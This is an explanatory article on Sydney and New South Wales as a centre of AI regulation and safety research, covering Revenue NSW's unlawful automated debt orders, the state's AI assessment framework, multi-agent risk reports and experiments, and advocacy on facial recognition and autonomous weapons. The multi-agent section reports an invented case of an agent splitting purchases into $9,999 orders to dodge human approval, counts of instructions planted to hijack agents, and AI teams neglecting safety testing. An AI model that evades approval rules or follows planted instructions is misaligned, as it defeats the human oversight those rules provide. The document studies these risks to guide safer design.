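# Sydney and New South Wales as a centre of AI research, safety and regulation in Australia

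## An unlawful debt system and the state's rules for its own AI

Sydney is the capital of New South Wales (NSW), Australia's most populous state. Several of the country's best-known AI safety and AI law groups are based in the city, and the state government has had binding rules for its own use of AI since 2022.

Those rules have a limited scope because Australia is a federation. The state runs its own agencies, schools and police, and it controls planning, so a NSW minister can decide how a public school uses a chatbot or whether a data centre goes ahead. The federal parliament in Canberra is responsible for law on the companies that build and sell AI. The federal government is still setting up its own arrangements. In July 2026 it announced an Office of AI to coordinate the national response to the technology, according to The Citizen's *Australia to create Office of AI to shape national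 artificial intelligence rules* (2026). NSW has a separate unit with nearly the same name, the Office for AI, which it announced ten months earlier to administer the rules for its own public servants.

The state's rules are easiest to judge against a system that did its damage before they existed.

### How Revenue NSW took money from bank accounts

When someone does not pay a debt to Revenue NSW, the agency that collects the state's taxes and fines, it can issue a garnishee order, which requires a third party who owes that person money to pay Revenue NSW instead. The third party can be an employer or a tenant, but it is typically a bank, because an account balance is legally a debt the bank owes its customer. The customer gets no warning of the order, though by then Revenue NSW has sent at least three notices about the fine and, where possible, the state has restricted the person's licence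 or car registration.

Only courts could once make garnishee orders, and they could consider the debtor's circumstances first. The Fines Act 1996 gave the power to an official, the Commissioner of Fines Administration, from 1998. Parliament seems to have paid little attention to this change. In *Revenue NSW* (2024), Paul Miller, the NSW Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about state agencies, could find no mention of garnishee orders in the minister's speech or the debate that followed. Members had argued about suspending licences and seizing property.

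At first, staff made the orders by hand. From 2016, software handled most of the process. The NSW Ombudsman's *Annexure A* (2021), a case study with a statement of facts that Revenue NSW helped to write, sets out the steps. A database, the Fines Enforcement System, held a record for each person with an unpaid fine. A second program, the Debt Profile Report, applied pre-programmed rules to those records, sorted people into profiles and selected the next enforcement step for each. Every night, Revenue NSW sent the major banks a file with the details of thousands of people, ordering each bank to take money from any account it held in their names. The agency issued 6,905 orders in the 2010–11 financial year and more than 1.6 million in 2018–19.

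The larger number includes orders that collected nothing because they went to banks where the person had no account, so it doesn't show how many people lost money. *Statement from Revenue CEO Scott Johnston* puts the average recovery at $498 against an average debt of $2,088, and says that Revenue NSW refunds people who cannot pay for food or essentials. Complaints to the Ombudsman rose as the number of orders grew. Some of the people complaining had a balance of zero, and some had no income other than payments from Centrelink, the federal welfare service. At first, neither they nor the Ombudsman's staff knew that software was choosing the accounts.

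Revenue NSW responded by setting a minimum balance that an order had to leave in the account, which was $523.10 at the time of the 2021 case study and $587.50 by 2024. (The Ombudsman's two reports give different start dates for this, August 2016 in the earlier one and March 2019 in the later.) In September 2018 Revenue NSW added a machine-learning model to identify vulnerable people and exclude them from the orders. Federal law also protects a welfare recipient's "saved amount", which equals the benefits paid into an account over the past four weeks minus withdrawals over the same period. If someone received $800 and withdrew $500, an order could not lawfully take the remaining $300. Banks have to apply this rule, and the Ombudsman later recommended that Revenue NSW remind them of it in every order.

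### Why software could not make the order

These changes resolved the Ombudsman's concerns about hardship, and the office discontinued that investigation. It still doubted that the process was legal. It had formally suggested that Revenue NSW get expert advice on this, but later found that Revenue NSW had consulted neither outside lawyers nor its own department's legal branch. The Ombudsman then sought an opinion from a senior barrister, James Emmett SC, who wrote it with Myles Pulsford.

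The argument rests on the wording of section 73 of the Fines Act, under which the Commissioner "may" make an order, and only if "satisfied" that the Act authorises enforcement against that person. The Commissioner can delegate the power to another public servant, but someone with authority has to hold it. Being satisfied is a state of mind that requires a person to have thought about the matter, and between early 2016 and March 2019 no authorised person had considered any particular order. "May" also leaves the official a choice. In the cases that Revenue NSW automated, that choice was fairly narrow because the Act required some form of civil enforcement. The official still had to choose between a garnishee order, a seizure of property and a charge on land, and decide whom to direct it to, but no official was making these decisions.

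In March 2019 Revenue NSW began requiring a staff member to approve each batch of files. The staff member received a "check summary report", which worked like a set of traffic lights for the whole batch, and approved the batch when every light was green. Revenue NSW thought this removed any legal doubt, but counsel disagreed. They accepted that one official might lawfully consider many orders together, but said that approving them merely because the lights were green was not enough. They doubted that the staff member was really satisfied of anything or exercising a discretion.

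After a further investigation that began in June 2023, the Ombudsman made formal findings of maladministration. He found that Revenue NSW's conduct in relation to fines was contrary to law from January 2016 to March 2019. He found it "wrong", a lesser category, from March 2019 to March 2022, because although lawful decisions may have been possible, the system gave staff no clear and complete basis for them and kept no clear record of them. The agency had also used the system for other debts owed to the state. Its conduct in relation to those debts was contrary to law from March 2018 to March 2019, and wrong for the following year because of an unacceptable risk that it was unlawful. The state's Solicitor General advised that the version in use since May 2022 complies with the Fines Act, and the Ombudsman accepted that Revenue NSW could reasonably rely on this advice. An Ombudsman cannot quash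 an order as a court can, but the NSW Government undertook to implement all of his recommendations.

In the NSW Ombudsman's *The new machinery of government* (2021), Miller had already drawn a wider argument from the case. He argued that when parliament gives a function to an official, the official cannot give it to a machine. A machine may help, but how much help the law permits depends on the wording of each power, so an agency has to check each statute and have lawyers on the design team from the start. Parliament can also change the statute if it wants more automation. He thought the state's published AI policies paid too little attention to this kind of law and much more to ethics. He also worried that complaints and court cases, which deal with one person at a time, may be too slow to remedy an error that software repeats across thousands of people.

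He did not know in 2021 how many other agencies had such systems. In 2024 his office published a count of 275 automated decision-making (ADM) systems in state and local government. ADM here means using a technical system to make, or help make, a decision about a person, whether or not the system learns from data.

### The parliamentary inquiry and the Office for AI

A committee of the state parliament held its own inquiry into AI in 2023 and 2024, and made 12 recommendations in July 2024. The committee wanted the government to use more AI and to have more control over it. It proposed a chief AI officer for the whole state, with counterparts in departments and agencies, to promote responsible use and advise the government on trends and risks, according to iTnews' *NSW gov asked to employ multiple 'chief AI officers'*. It also asked for an Office of AI, a study of where existing law fails to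 deal with AI, and a register of automated decision-making systems.

The recommendation to create an Office for AI had the clearest result. The government agreed in principle in October 2024 to investigate the idea and announced the Office in September 2025, for an initial two years, according to InnovationAus' *NSW government sets up centralised AI office*. Its job is to set standards, advise agencies and teach public servants about AI. iTnews' *NSW Office for AI appoints its first director* reported that the director, Daniel Roelink, had 13 posts to fill and no special funding. He did not become the state's chief AI officer. The Office answers to Laura Christie, the government's chief information and digital officer, who runs Digital NSW, a branch of the Department of Customer Service. Revenue NSW, the agency with the worst record under the state's AI rules, is part of the same department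 and has the same departmental head as the Office.

The Office for AI may be changing its name to NSW GovAI. On Digital NSW's website, the *AI Review Committee* page lists NSW GovAI as the coordinator of referrals. One version of the *NSW AI Operational Policy* page also gives NSW GovAI as the contact, but another still gives the Office for AI. There seems to have been no public announcement of a change, and nothing suggests that NSW GovAI is a new body with different powers.

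### From a long form to a scored one

The Office mainly runs a risk assessment, which became mandatory in 2022 under the name AI Assurance Framework. It applied to all AI projects in departments and agencies, except those using a widely available commercial product without customising it, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *NSW Government Artificial Intelligence Assurance Framework*. "Responsible Officers" answered the questions and rated the risk themselves. A panel of 11 experts was to help develop the framework and advise on its use. It was the first such panel for any Australian government, according to iTnews' *NSW govt names inaugural AI committee members*.

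In 2024 the government revised the assessment, renamed it the AI Assessment Framework and joined it to its existing checks on digital projects. The NSW Government's *New AI Framework upholds safe use of transformative technology* announced that higher-risk projects costing more than $5 million would now go to the AI Review Committee, the successor to the expert panel. According to the federal catalogue Australian Government Architecture, agencies could escalate a system to the committee only if its risk remained high after they had applied all their safeguards. An agency that judged its safeguards sufficient could therefore still decide not to send a project to the committee.

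The redesign of January 2026 removed most of that discretion, and agencies no longer pick their own risk rating. An agency answers 16 questions on matters such as how far the system acts alone, what data it uses and what kind of decision it influences. Scoring logic then produces the risk level, before counting any safeguards. Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework*, a case study for public servants, describes the rest of the workbook, which provides a list of mandatory tasks with the result and an optional section for examining particular risks in more depth. At the end, someone signs off the assessment, and the agency enters any high-risk or critical-risk system in its AI register and refers it to the committee. The agency must repeat the assessment if the system's data, features or purpose change.

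The NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* gives the example of a public chatbot that helps people apply for services. The chatbot is rated high risk because it could collect sensitive personal information and influence the advice people get. It therefore needs a privacy impact assessment, a cyber security review and a legal review, must meet accessibility requirements, and goes to the committee.

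Researchers at Data61, the data science arm of the national science agency CSIRO, helped to refine the scoring. CSIRO's *Building trust in government AI* describes its four layers. The first picks out uses that are dangerous whether a person or a machine does the job, such as those where harm is irreversible. The second looks for bad combinations, such as sensitive data with no way for people to seek redress. The third is a safety net for high risks that the first two missed. The fourth is a cumulative score used as a cross-check, and any mismatch flags an unusual case. The team tested the logic on more than 2,400 use cases, including 20 reference cases with a known rating. CSIRO reports that the test consistently identified the high-risk cases, but it gives no error rate, and 20 reference cases is a small sample.

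The agency still supplies the answers, a limit that no scoring can fix, and Digital NSW's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page still describes the framework as self-assessment. If an official thinks of a system as an assistant when in practice it decides, the system will get a low score.

The new version is faster. Daniel Ward of the Office for AI, in an interview for Digital NSW's *AI for public servants*, said the old form could take upwards of 40 hours and needed a lot of specialist help even for trivial uses. The new first part takes 15 minutes. (The government's announcement promised less than 30, down from days.) Fifteen minutes is not long to think about a system that may affect thousands of people, but the deeper toolkit remains for the riskier uses. The old form also used up the time of privacy and security experts on projects that did not need them, and its length gave people a strong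 reason to decide that what they were building was not really AI. Agencies may well find more problems with a short assessment done early, while the design can still change, than with a long one they put off.

### Would the rules have caught the debt system?

The NSW AI Operational Policy, which replaced an older ethics policy in August 2026, now requires agencies to use the framework. *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy* (Gliddon, 2026) reported that every agency must appoint an accountable official, register all its AI uses on the framework's platform, assess those that need it and refer the high-risk and critical-risk ones to the committee. The accountable officials and the registration partly meet the parliamentary inquiry's call for departmental AI officers and a register. The policy is not mandatory for local councils, although the Ombudsman included them in its count of ADM.

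The policy does not apply to standard automation that follows predefined logic and generates no predictions or recommendations for use in decisions. One example it gives is "deterministic rules-based processes", which always produce the same output for the same input. This fairly describes most of the garnishee system. The Debt Profile Report was a rule engine, and only the model added in 2018 to protect vulnerable people learned from data. Read literally, the policy would apply to that model but not to the rule-based software that took the money.

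The rules could be read differently, because the Debt Profile Report selected people for enforcement, which looks a lot like a recommendation that feeds a decision. But registration would depend on a careful official insisting on it, in an agency that had run the system for years without asking a lawyer. Miller, by contrast, told agencies to involve lawyers in automation "whether that involves Artificial Intelligence or otherwise", as quoted in Government News' *Revenue NSW automated debt recovery unlawful, Ombudsman finds*. *How we define AI*, from Service NSW, another state agency, also counts both rule-based systems and AI as automated decision-making.

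If Revenue NSW had registered the system, it would surely have scored badly. *The NSW AI Assessment Framework* (NSW Government, 2024) already listed automated decisions on issuing infringements as an example of elevated risk, and the current scoring takes account of vulnerable people, human override and whether a mistake can be corrected. A high rating would probably have meant a compulsory legal review. That review is the part of the framework most likely to have stopped the orders, since a lawyer could have found the flaw by reading section 73.

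The AI Review Committee would have been a weaker protection because it can only advise. Digital NSW leaves "full decision-making authority and accountability" with the agency, and in the garnishee case Revenue NSW did not follow the Ombudsman's good advice to consult a lawyer. Advice from the federal equivalent is also non-binding, according to the Australian Government's *About the AI Review Committee*. The NSW committee's 12 members are well qualified. Its chair is Edward Santow, a former federal Human Rights Commissioner, who directs the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney with Nicholas Davis. Bill Simpson-Young, another member, runs Gradient Institute, a research non-profit whose staff commented on a draft of the Ombudsman's 2021 report. The rest include specialists in privacy, data science and cyber security, an assistant police commissioner, and Christie,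 who oversees the Office for AI.

Older systems are a further problem. In October 2025, a year and a half after the Ombudsman's findings, the state's Auditor-General examined how Revenue NSW treats people in hardship. The Audit Office of NSW's *Revenue NSW’s administration of hardship assistance* (2025) records that staff told the auditors the agency's AI and automation tools dated from 2018, before the framework. Revenue NSW had done an ethics assessment of the vulnerability model in 2021 and had not repeated it. iTnews' *Revenue NSW directed to document its AI risk* reported that the agency had not revisited its risk assessment for the garnishee system since 2023, and that no rule required it to put the older tools through the framework. The auditors gave the department until October 2026 to have a current risk assessment for every tool. The duty to register all AI uses may now cover the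 vulnerability model, but it does less to cover the rule-based tools.

An AI policy can sensibly leave out simple automation, such as spreadsheet macros, that doesn't need a risk assessment. But assessing the remaining systems now takes much less time. At 40 hours each, the 275 ADM systems in the Ombudsman's count would have taken 11,000 hours to assess, whereas the first part of the assessment would now take about 70 hours in total, at 15 minutes each. The government could extend the duty to every system that helps to decide something about a person, whether or not it learns from data, with little extra work for most agencies.

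## Technical safety research and the people who do it

Gradient Institute, the Sydney non-profit whose chief executive sits on the AI Review Committee, has written two reports on how groups of AI agents can fail even when each agent works well alone. AI agents are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions and responding to the results. Several agents that work together or affect one another form a multi-agent system. The NSW assessment can miss failures of this kind because agencies answer its questions about one system at a time.

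### Who pays for Gradient Institute

The insurer IAG, CSIRO's Data61 and the University of Sydney announced Gradient Institute together in December 2018 (University of Sydney, 2018). IAG and the university are still its foundation members, and its headquarters are on the university's campus.

The insurer IAG has given Gradient Institute large grants since the institute began, according to the institute's *2025 Impact Report*. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, funds its AI literacy work and its work with charities, and the federal industry department paid for both multi-agent reports. The institute describes itself as independent. It has no shareholders and sells no AI products, but one of its funders is the charity of an AI developer and another uses AI on a large scale.

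### Why safe agents can make an unsafe team

The first report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), is for organisations that control all the agents they use. Its central claim is that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Each agent sees only part of the task and is poor at judging whether another agent's work is sound, so an early mistake can pass from one agent to the next and become harder to undo with each step.

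One of the report's invented examples is a manufacturer with four agents. The first, which forecasts demand, handles seasonal trends and complex market data well but misreads 10.5K units on a bar chart as 105K. The second agent orders materials for 105,000 units and pays extra for fast delivery. The third reorganises the factory, moves workers off other products and books overtime. The fourth reserves a fleet of trucks and warehouse space in three states. By the time a manager notices, the company has committed millions of dollars.

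Reid and colleagues call this a cascading reliability failure, in which one agent makes an error and the others build on it. The last three agents correctly processed the number they received, so testing any of them alone would have found nothing wrong. A human buyer might have queried a tenfold jump in orders, but agents built on large language models (LLMs) typically accept what another agent sends them.

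The report defines five other failure modes. In an inter-agent communication failure, meaning is lost or changed between agents. For example, an agent managing a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. A second agent, which writes public announcements, takes this to mean "fixed" and tells residents to use power normally, which causes another blackout. An agent with deficient theory of mind acts on wrong assumptions about what other agents know or will do. For example, one agent might order a huge stock of game consoles to meet a surge in demand while another raises the price by 250% and ends the surge.

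Monoculture collapse and conformity bias can both produce a false consensus among AI agents. Monoculture collapse happens when agents built on the same or similar models have the same blind spots, even if they never communicate. For example, five fraud-detection agents might all miss the same fraud, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Conformity bias arises when agents discuss a problem and adopt and reinforce one another's mistakes.

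In the remaining failure mode, mixed motive dynamics, each agent competently pursues its own target and the organisation does worse as a result. In the report's example, one agent is responsible for keeping products in stock and another for limiting the cash tied up in them. The second starts to require the chief financial officer's approval for orders above $10,000. The first responds by splitting its orders into purchases of $9,999, so large decisions no longer get the human approval the rule was meant to ensure.

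### Testing the whole system in stages

Since tests of single agents cannot rule out these failures, Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole system in four stages, each of which exposes people to a little more risk. The first is simulation, in which the real agents deal with simplified problems in a virtual environment. The second is a sandbox, which has realistic conditions but is cut off from the outside world. The third is a pilot, which uses the system for real on a small scale, with additional safeguards and closer human supervision. The fourth is full deployment, with monitoring for known failures and a way for staff or users to report new ones. If a stage's results conflict with earlier ones, the organisation should find out why before continuing.

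Simulation is the main method used before deployment, but it has to be repeated many times because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. The agents must also be set up exactly as they will be in use, because changing the wording of a prompt or adding a tool in effect creates a different agent.

Even a careful simulation leaves things out, so the report suggests a safety factor. If a failure occurs in a proportion *p* of simulated runs, the organisation multiplies *p* by a number *n* to estimate the rate in real use, choosing a larger *n* when it has less confidence in the simulation. With a simulated failure rate of 2% and a safety factor of 5, it would plan for 10%. The choice of *n* is a matter of judgement, and multiplying doesn't help with a failure that never appeared in the simulation, because the estimate stays at zero. The report recommends red teaming for rare failures,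 in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail. In pilots, the extra supervision can hide coordination problems that emerge once the supervisors step back.

### When the agents belong to different organisations

The second report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), deals with agents that cross organisational boundaries. It was the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute, the federal body that studies and assesses risks from advanced AI, according to Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*. The report distinguishes three tiers according to how much governance the interacting agents share.

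Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can apply any control itself. One of the most useful controls is the structured handoff, in which agents pass each other a form with fixed fields instead of free text. Suppose a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a sentence. The booking agent treats the traveller as an executive leaving from head office, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. With a form, the fields for departure airport and cabin class would arrive empty, and the booking agent would stop and ask for those details.

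The organisation can also check the final result against the original request, or use agents built on different models. Mixing models may help less than expected. Kim and colleagues, whom Reid and colleagues cite, evaluated more than 350 models and found that when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Federated governance applies when several organisations' agents interact under agreed rules. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026), a guide from the federal National AI Centre, gives the example of a business's agent placing an order with a supplier's agent. Neither company can inspect or reconfigure the other's agent, so their agreement has to include some of the controls. The agreement can define terms such as "deadline", which the two sides may understand differently even when they use the same form. It can also require joint testing and set out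 how to resolve disputes. Shared infrastructure can then enforce message formats and usage limits.

Those limits matter most when agents share a resource. An organisation that tells its agents to use less will lose out to organisations that don't, so a limit has to apply to everyone. In simulations by Piatti and colleagues, LLM agents with neutral instructions usually exhausted a shared fishery or pasture quickly, although they could have used it sustainably.

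Open environments have no common rules. Solomon's example is an agent that searches the web for the best price on materials and meets sales agents, pricing bots or something malicious, but cannot check who runs them. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile. An organisation can limit its own agent to a narrow task with few permissions, which makes it safer but much less useful, or adopt voluntary standards that let agents prove their identity and build a reputation. Technical standards for such credentials exist, but there is no widely trusted issuer, and nobody has the authority to stop a failure spreading across several platforms.

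The organisation therefore has less direct control at each tier, relying first on its own settings, then on contracts, and then on public infrastructure that mostly does not exist yet. The report describes entering a higher tier as a choice, but an organisation can also do so unintentionally. The report warns that a service designed for human customers is no longer under singular governance once a customer sends an agent to use it. The public chatbot that NSW gives as an example of a high-risk system would change tier in this way once applicants sent agents to use it.

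Much of this is still ahead of practice. Few of the companies consulted for the paper in mid-2026 had deliberately connected their agents to one another, except in coding tools that start extra agents to share out a task. Walmart uses agents to negotiate with suppliers, but people still negotiate for the suppliers. But hostile instructions aimed at agents are already common. A risk assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, counted 506 attempts to plant such instructions in 72 hours.

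### How the claim fares in experiments

Neither report presents its own experiments. The first offers methods and invented cases, while the second draws on published research and the consultations with industry. The experimental evidence comes from other studies. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks and found that the teams were better at achieving business goals but less aligned. Researchers at Harvard, the Constellation Institute and Anthropic looked for the cause in a follow-up, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). They ran teams and single agents built on the same five Claude models.

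In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. They could not do both, so they had to choose which goal to sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 people. That alone would cost $108,000, an average of $1,080 across all 100 patients.

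The single agent did the whole job. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not contact one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 with the other models.

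Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, and so less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix it, often because the fault lay outside their own part of the job. Once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the software, discovered the problem and tried to fix it, the average gap across the models shrank from 24 points to 4. Another AI model identified these behaviours in the transcripts. It had to quote evidence for each one, but it also had access to the outcome of the run, which could have influenced its labels. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

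Gradient's central claim is modest, since "does not guarantee" needs only one counterexample, and these experiments supply several. They also give an idea of the size of the effect, which the reports could not. The effect ranges from almost nothing to very large, and a model's result on one task is a poor guide to its result on another. This variation is a good reason to follow the first report's advice to test the whole system and compare it with a single agent.

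The experiments fit the details of the reports less well. The 2025 report concentrates on failures caused by unreliable agents, yet the most capable model showed the largest gap on the sepsis task. The report's six failure modes also don't include diffusion of responsibility. The 2026 report comes closer because it describes a risk called the "task verification gap", where no agent checks the system's output against the user's overall task. But it also recommends giving each agent an explicit role, and narrow roles were part of the problem in the experiments.

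Reviewers did not reliably help, even when told to look for safety problems across the whole system. The most dependable remedy was for the project manager both to write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the finished product, with authority to change anyone's code. An organisation that follows Gradient's advice on checking the final output would do well to let the agent that checks it fix any problems it finds.

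These findings have limits. The researchers used only Claude models and chose the sepsis and news tasks because earlier work had already found a gap there. They also treated the single agent's choice as the right one. Someone who cared mainly about the cost target might say the team of agents had simply chosen differently, although that is hard to defend when a missed case means a death.

### The AI Safety Institute and CSIRO

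Gradient had pressed for a national safety institute since July 2023, through four formal submissions and a presentation to officials in Canberra. The government announced one in November 2025, with $30 million over four years. Australia's AI Safety Institute is a federal body run from Canberra, within the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It began work on 2 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*.

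Andrew Charlton, then the assistant minister responsible for technology, said in *AI Safety Forum*, a July 2026 speech in Sydney, that the institute was already testing frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) with technical partners. Kate Conroy heads the institute, and its staff include people who used to work at Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. The institute also advises regulators but is not one itself. In May the government signed agreements with the equivalent institutes in Britain and Canada to share testing methods and expertise.

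Both projects that Charlton singled out rely on outside researchers. One was Gradient's second report, which was also the institute's first publication. Gradient had argued for the institute, and its role may simply reflect how few Australian groups do this work. CSIRO leads the other project, on alignment, or making sure that AI systems do what people intend. It is studying how humans can supervise and verify the work of very capable systems when there is too much to check by hand. Charlton expected results before the end of 2026.

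CSIRO's Data61, which helped NSW redesign its risk assessment, has also worked with Gradient to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other security tasks. This was part of joint tests by an international network of safety institutes. People from Data61, the UK institute, several companies and the NSW Government reviewed Gradient's first report before publication. Its acknowledgements include Daniel Roelink, now the director of the state's Office for AI.

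Gradient says that major Australian organisations have used the first report to draw up governance checklists, but does not name them. Abroad, the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, refers to Gradient's report, and a centre at the University of California, Berkeley cites it extensively in guidance on managing the risks of agents.

### A forum, a shared office and a fellowship

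Sydney also has a small community of people who are trying to enter the field or want to follow it. Its largest event is the Australian AI Safety Forum. Almost 100 people came to the first one in November 2024, according to EIN Presswire's *Experts Converge on Sydney to Tackle AI Safety Challenges* (2024). It was held at the Sydney Knowledge Hub at the University of Sydney, where Gradient has its office. The forum returned to the university on 7 and 8 July 2026. *Takeaways from the Australian AI Safety Forum*, by a software engineer who took part, describes a mix of researchers, policymakers, companies and civil society groups.

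The Sydney AI Safety Space offers free desks in Chippendale, an inner suburb near the university, to anyone interested in AI safety. In 2026 it held an evening for people who wanted to understand a federal parliamentary inquiry into AI and perhaps write to it. The Space's *Sydney Watch Party* records that 26 people went. They watched an online panel organised by AI Safety ANZ, a network for Australia and New Zealand, with speakers from Gradient, the Uniting Church and the advocacy group Good Ancestors, among others.

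The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship is the most demanding of these activities. Its third round was advertised for January to March 2026, with ten weeks of discussions, talks, mentoring and project work, including seven weeks in person. Fellows attend every Saturday and can also come on a weekday. They receive free lunches and computing power for experiments but no pay, which probably rules out some people who would have to give up work to take part.

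Five people took part in the first round of the Sydney AI Safety Fellowship. According to the *Sydney AI Safety Fellowship Review*, only one had a research project, and the others spent the seven weeks working out whether and how to move into AI safety. Three of the five now work in the field, and a fourth co-founded an organisation on existential risk that still exists, though he has moved on to other things. This is a high proportion of a very small group, but the organisers warn that it does not measure the programme's effect, since some fellows might have entered the field anyway. The second round was held online, which the organisers thought much less effective than meeting in person, though several of its participants also work in the field now.

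Some of this work also takes place in other cities. The organisers hoped to run a Melbourne group in 2026 if enough people applied. Gradient partners with RMIT University in Melbourne on research into how policy can keep up with AI, and with the Australian National University in Canberra to help train AI safety researchers. Students there have studied how models learn early in training and how to make multi-agent systems reliable.

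## Law and public advocacy at Sydney's universities

Some researchers at Sydney's universities want to change what the law lets companies, police forces and armies do with AI. The most detailed proposal came from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS). The institute's directors, Edward Santow and Nicholas Davis, both sit on the state's AI Review Committee.

### A model law for facial recognition

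Cameras can collect face data from a distance, often without the person knowing. Australian privacy law covers some of this collection. In 2021 the federal privacy commissioner found breaches by the Australian Federal Police and by Clearview AI, a company that sells searches of face images copied from the web. But such enforcement is rare, as the Human Technology Institute (2022) pointed out when it argued for a dedicated law.

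*Facial Recognition Technology* (Davis, Perry and Santow, 2022) outlined what that law should contain. The law would apply to anyone who develops or operates the technology in Australia, including government agencies, companies and individuals who use it to sort family photos.

The developer or operator would first rate five factors as moderate, significant or extreme: where the system is used, what it does with a face, how well it performs, what decisions depend on it, and whether people can freely refuse. A system is normally base-level risk if every factor is moderate, elevated risk if at least one is significant, and high risk if any is extreme. The operator can argue for a lower grade if the circumstances or safeguards justify it.

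Checking a face against one stored record, as a phone does when it unlocks, starts at moderate risk. Searching for a face among many records starts at significant risk. Inferring someone's emotions, health or intentions starts at extreme risk, partly because nobody has shown that it works reliably. When the US standards agency NIST tested 293 face-search algorithms, the share of true matches they missed ranged from a few tenths of one per cent to more than half.

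Suppose a supermarket scans customers' faces to spot known shoplifters and puts up a sign at the entrance. The location counts as an extreme risk because anyone can walk in without showing identification. The search counts as a significant risk, and so does relying on a sign for consent, because a sign does not give every customer a real chance to refuse. The law would therefore presume the system is high risk and forbid it. A bank that lets customers log in with their face instead of a password would probably get the lowest risk grade.

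Even a base-level system would need an impact assessment, which the regulator would publish. An operator could often rely on the assessment its supplier had registered. The Privacy Act would apply without its usual exemptions for small businesses, political parties and others. Operators would have to tell people that the technology was in use and why, and generally offer them another way to get the same service.

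If the risk were elevated, the operator would also have to do its own assessment, train its staff and provide human review of any important decision. It would owe a duty of care to the people whose faces it scanned, and they could take action if it breached that duty.

High-risk systems would be illegal, with three exceptions. The regulator could authorise a particular system, such as a phone app that describes other people's expressions to a blind user. Universities could use high-risk systems in supervised research that makes no real decisions about people. Police and security agencies could use them under a separate set of rules.

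Those rules would limit high-risk systems to serious crimes (for example, those with a minimum sentence of three years or more), identifying the dead and some searches for missing people. A match could not be the only evidence of someone's identity, and police could not use the technology to find whistleblowers or journalists' sources. Police would need a "face warrant" from a judge or similar independent authority to scan members of the public who are not suspects, whether live or routinely. The warrant would be for a specific purpose and a limited time.

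The warrant deals with a problem that the Court of Appeal of England and Wales identified in 2020, when it ruled against South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The court found that individual officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. A warrant would give much of that discretion to someone outside the police.

Like the NSW framework, the model law starts with self-assessment, but its later checks are stronger. The regulator could audit an assessment and substitute its own rating, and anyone affected could complain to the regulator.

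The main alternative to the model law is a ban on facial recognition. San Francisco stopped its police from using much of the technology in 2019. Davis and colleagues call this kind of measure a blunt instrument because it leaves other uses unregulated, and they say a complete ban would stop uses that help people. But a ban is easier to enforce than a system of grades, exceptions and warrants. The model law would still let police run facial recognition on recordings they had lawfully obtained, so a person at a protest could not be sure of staying anonymous. UTS funded the work, and its donors include Microsoft, which has facial recognition products and gave money to a UTS programme on responsible technology.

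The Human Rights Law Centre, a legal advocacy group, welcomed the proposal and urged Mark Dreyfus, then the federal Attorney-General, to act on it (Feyder 2022, *New laws needed to address facial recognition technology*). Four years later, no Australian government appears to have adopted it. A federal act could bind companies and federal agencies, but Davis and colleagues also wanted the states to pass matching laws, which NSW would need to cover its own police.

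### Toby Walsh and autonomous weapons

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the UNSW AI Institute at the University of New South Wales, has campaigned for more than a decade against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. An example is a drone that searches an area and kills anyone who fits a description. Remotely piloted drones are not autonomous in this sense, because a pilot picks the target. In 2015 Walsh helped to organise an open letter, signed by thousands of AI and robotics researchers, that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

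According to the letter, if one major military power develops these weapons, the others will follow, starting an arms race. The weapons will become cheap because, unlike nuclear weapons, they need no rare materials. Armies will buy them in large quantities, and some will eventually reach the black market. The buyers will include terrorists, warlords and dictators, who will find them well suited to assassinating people, controlling a population or killing members of one ethnic group. Walsh adds that a massacre used to require many people willing to carry it out, whereas a single programmer might direct thousands of machines. The letter argues that states should agree not to start the race because it would leave the world worse off.

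The premise about cost has held up well. The war in Ukraine has shown how quickly armies can build armed drones in large numbers. The conclusion is harder to support, because an arms race can be bad for everyone and still be impossible to stop.

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued that robots could eventually kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do, because a robot does not panic, seek revenge or need to shoot first to protect itself. Walsh replies that nobody knows how to build a machine that reliably follows the laws of war, and that an enemy could hack one that did. The first objection may weaken as the technology improves, but his worry about who gets the weapons would remain, because a more precise weapon would also help someone who ignores the laws of war pick out victims.

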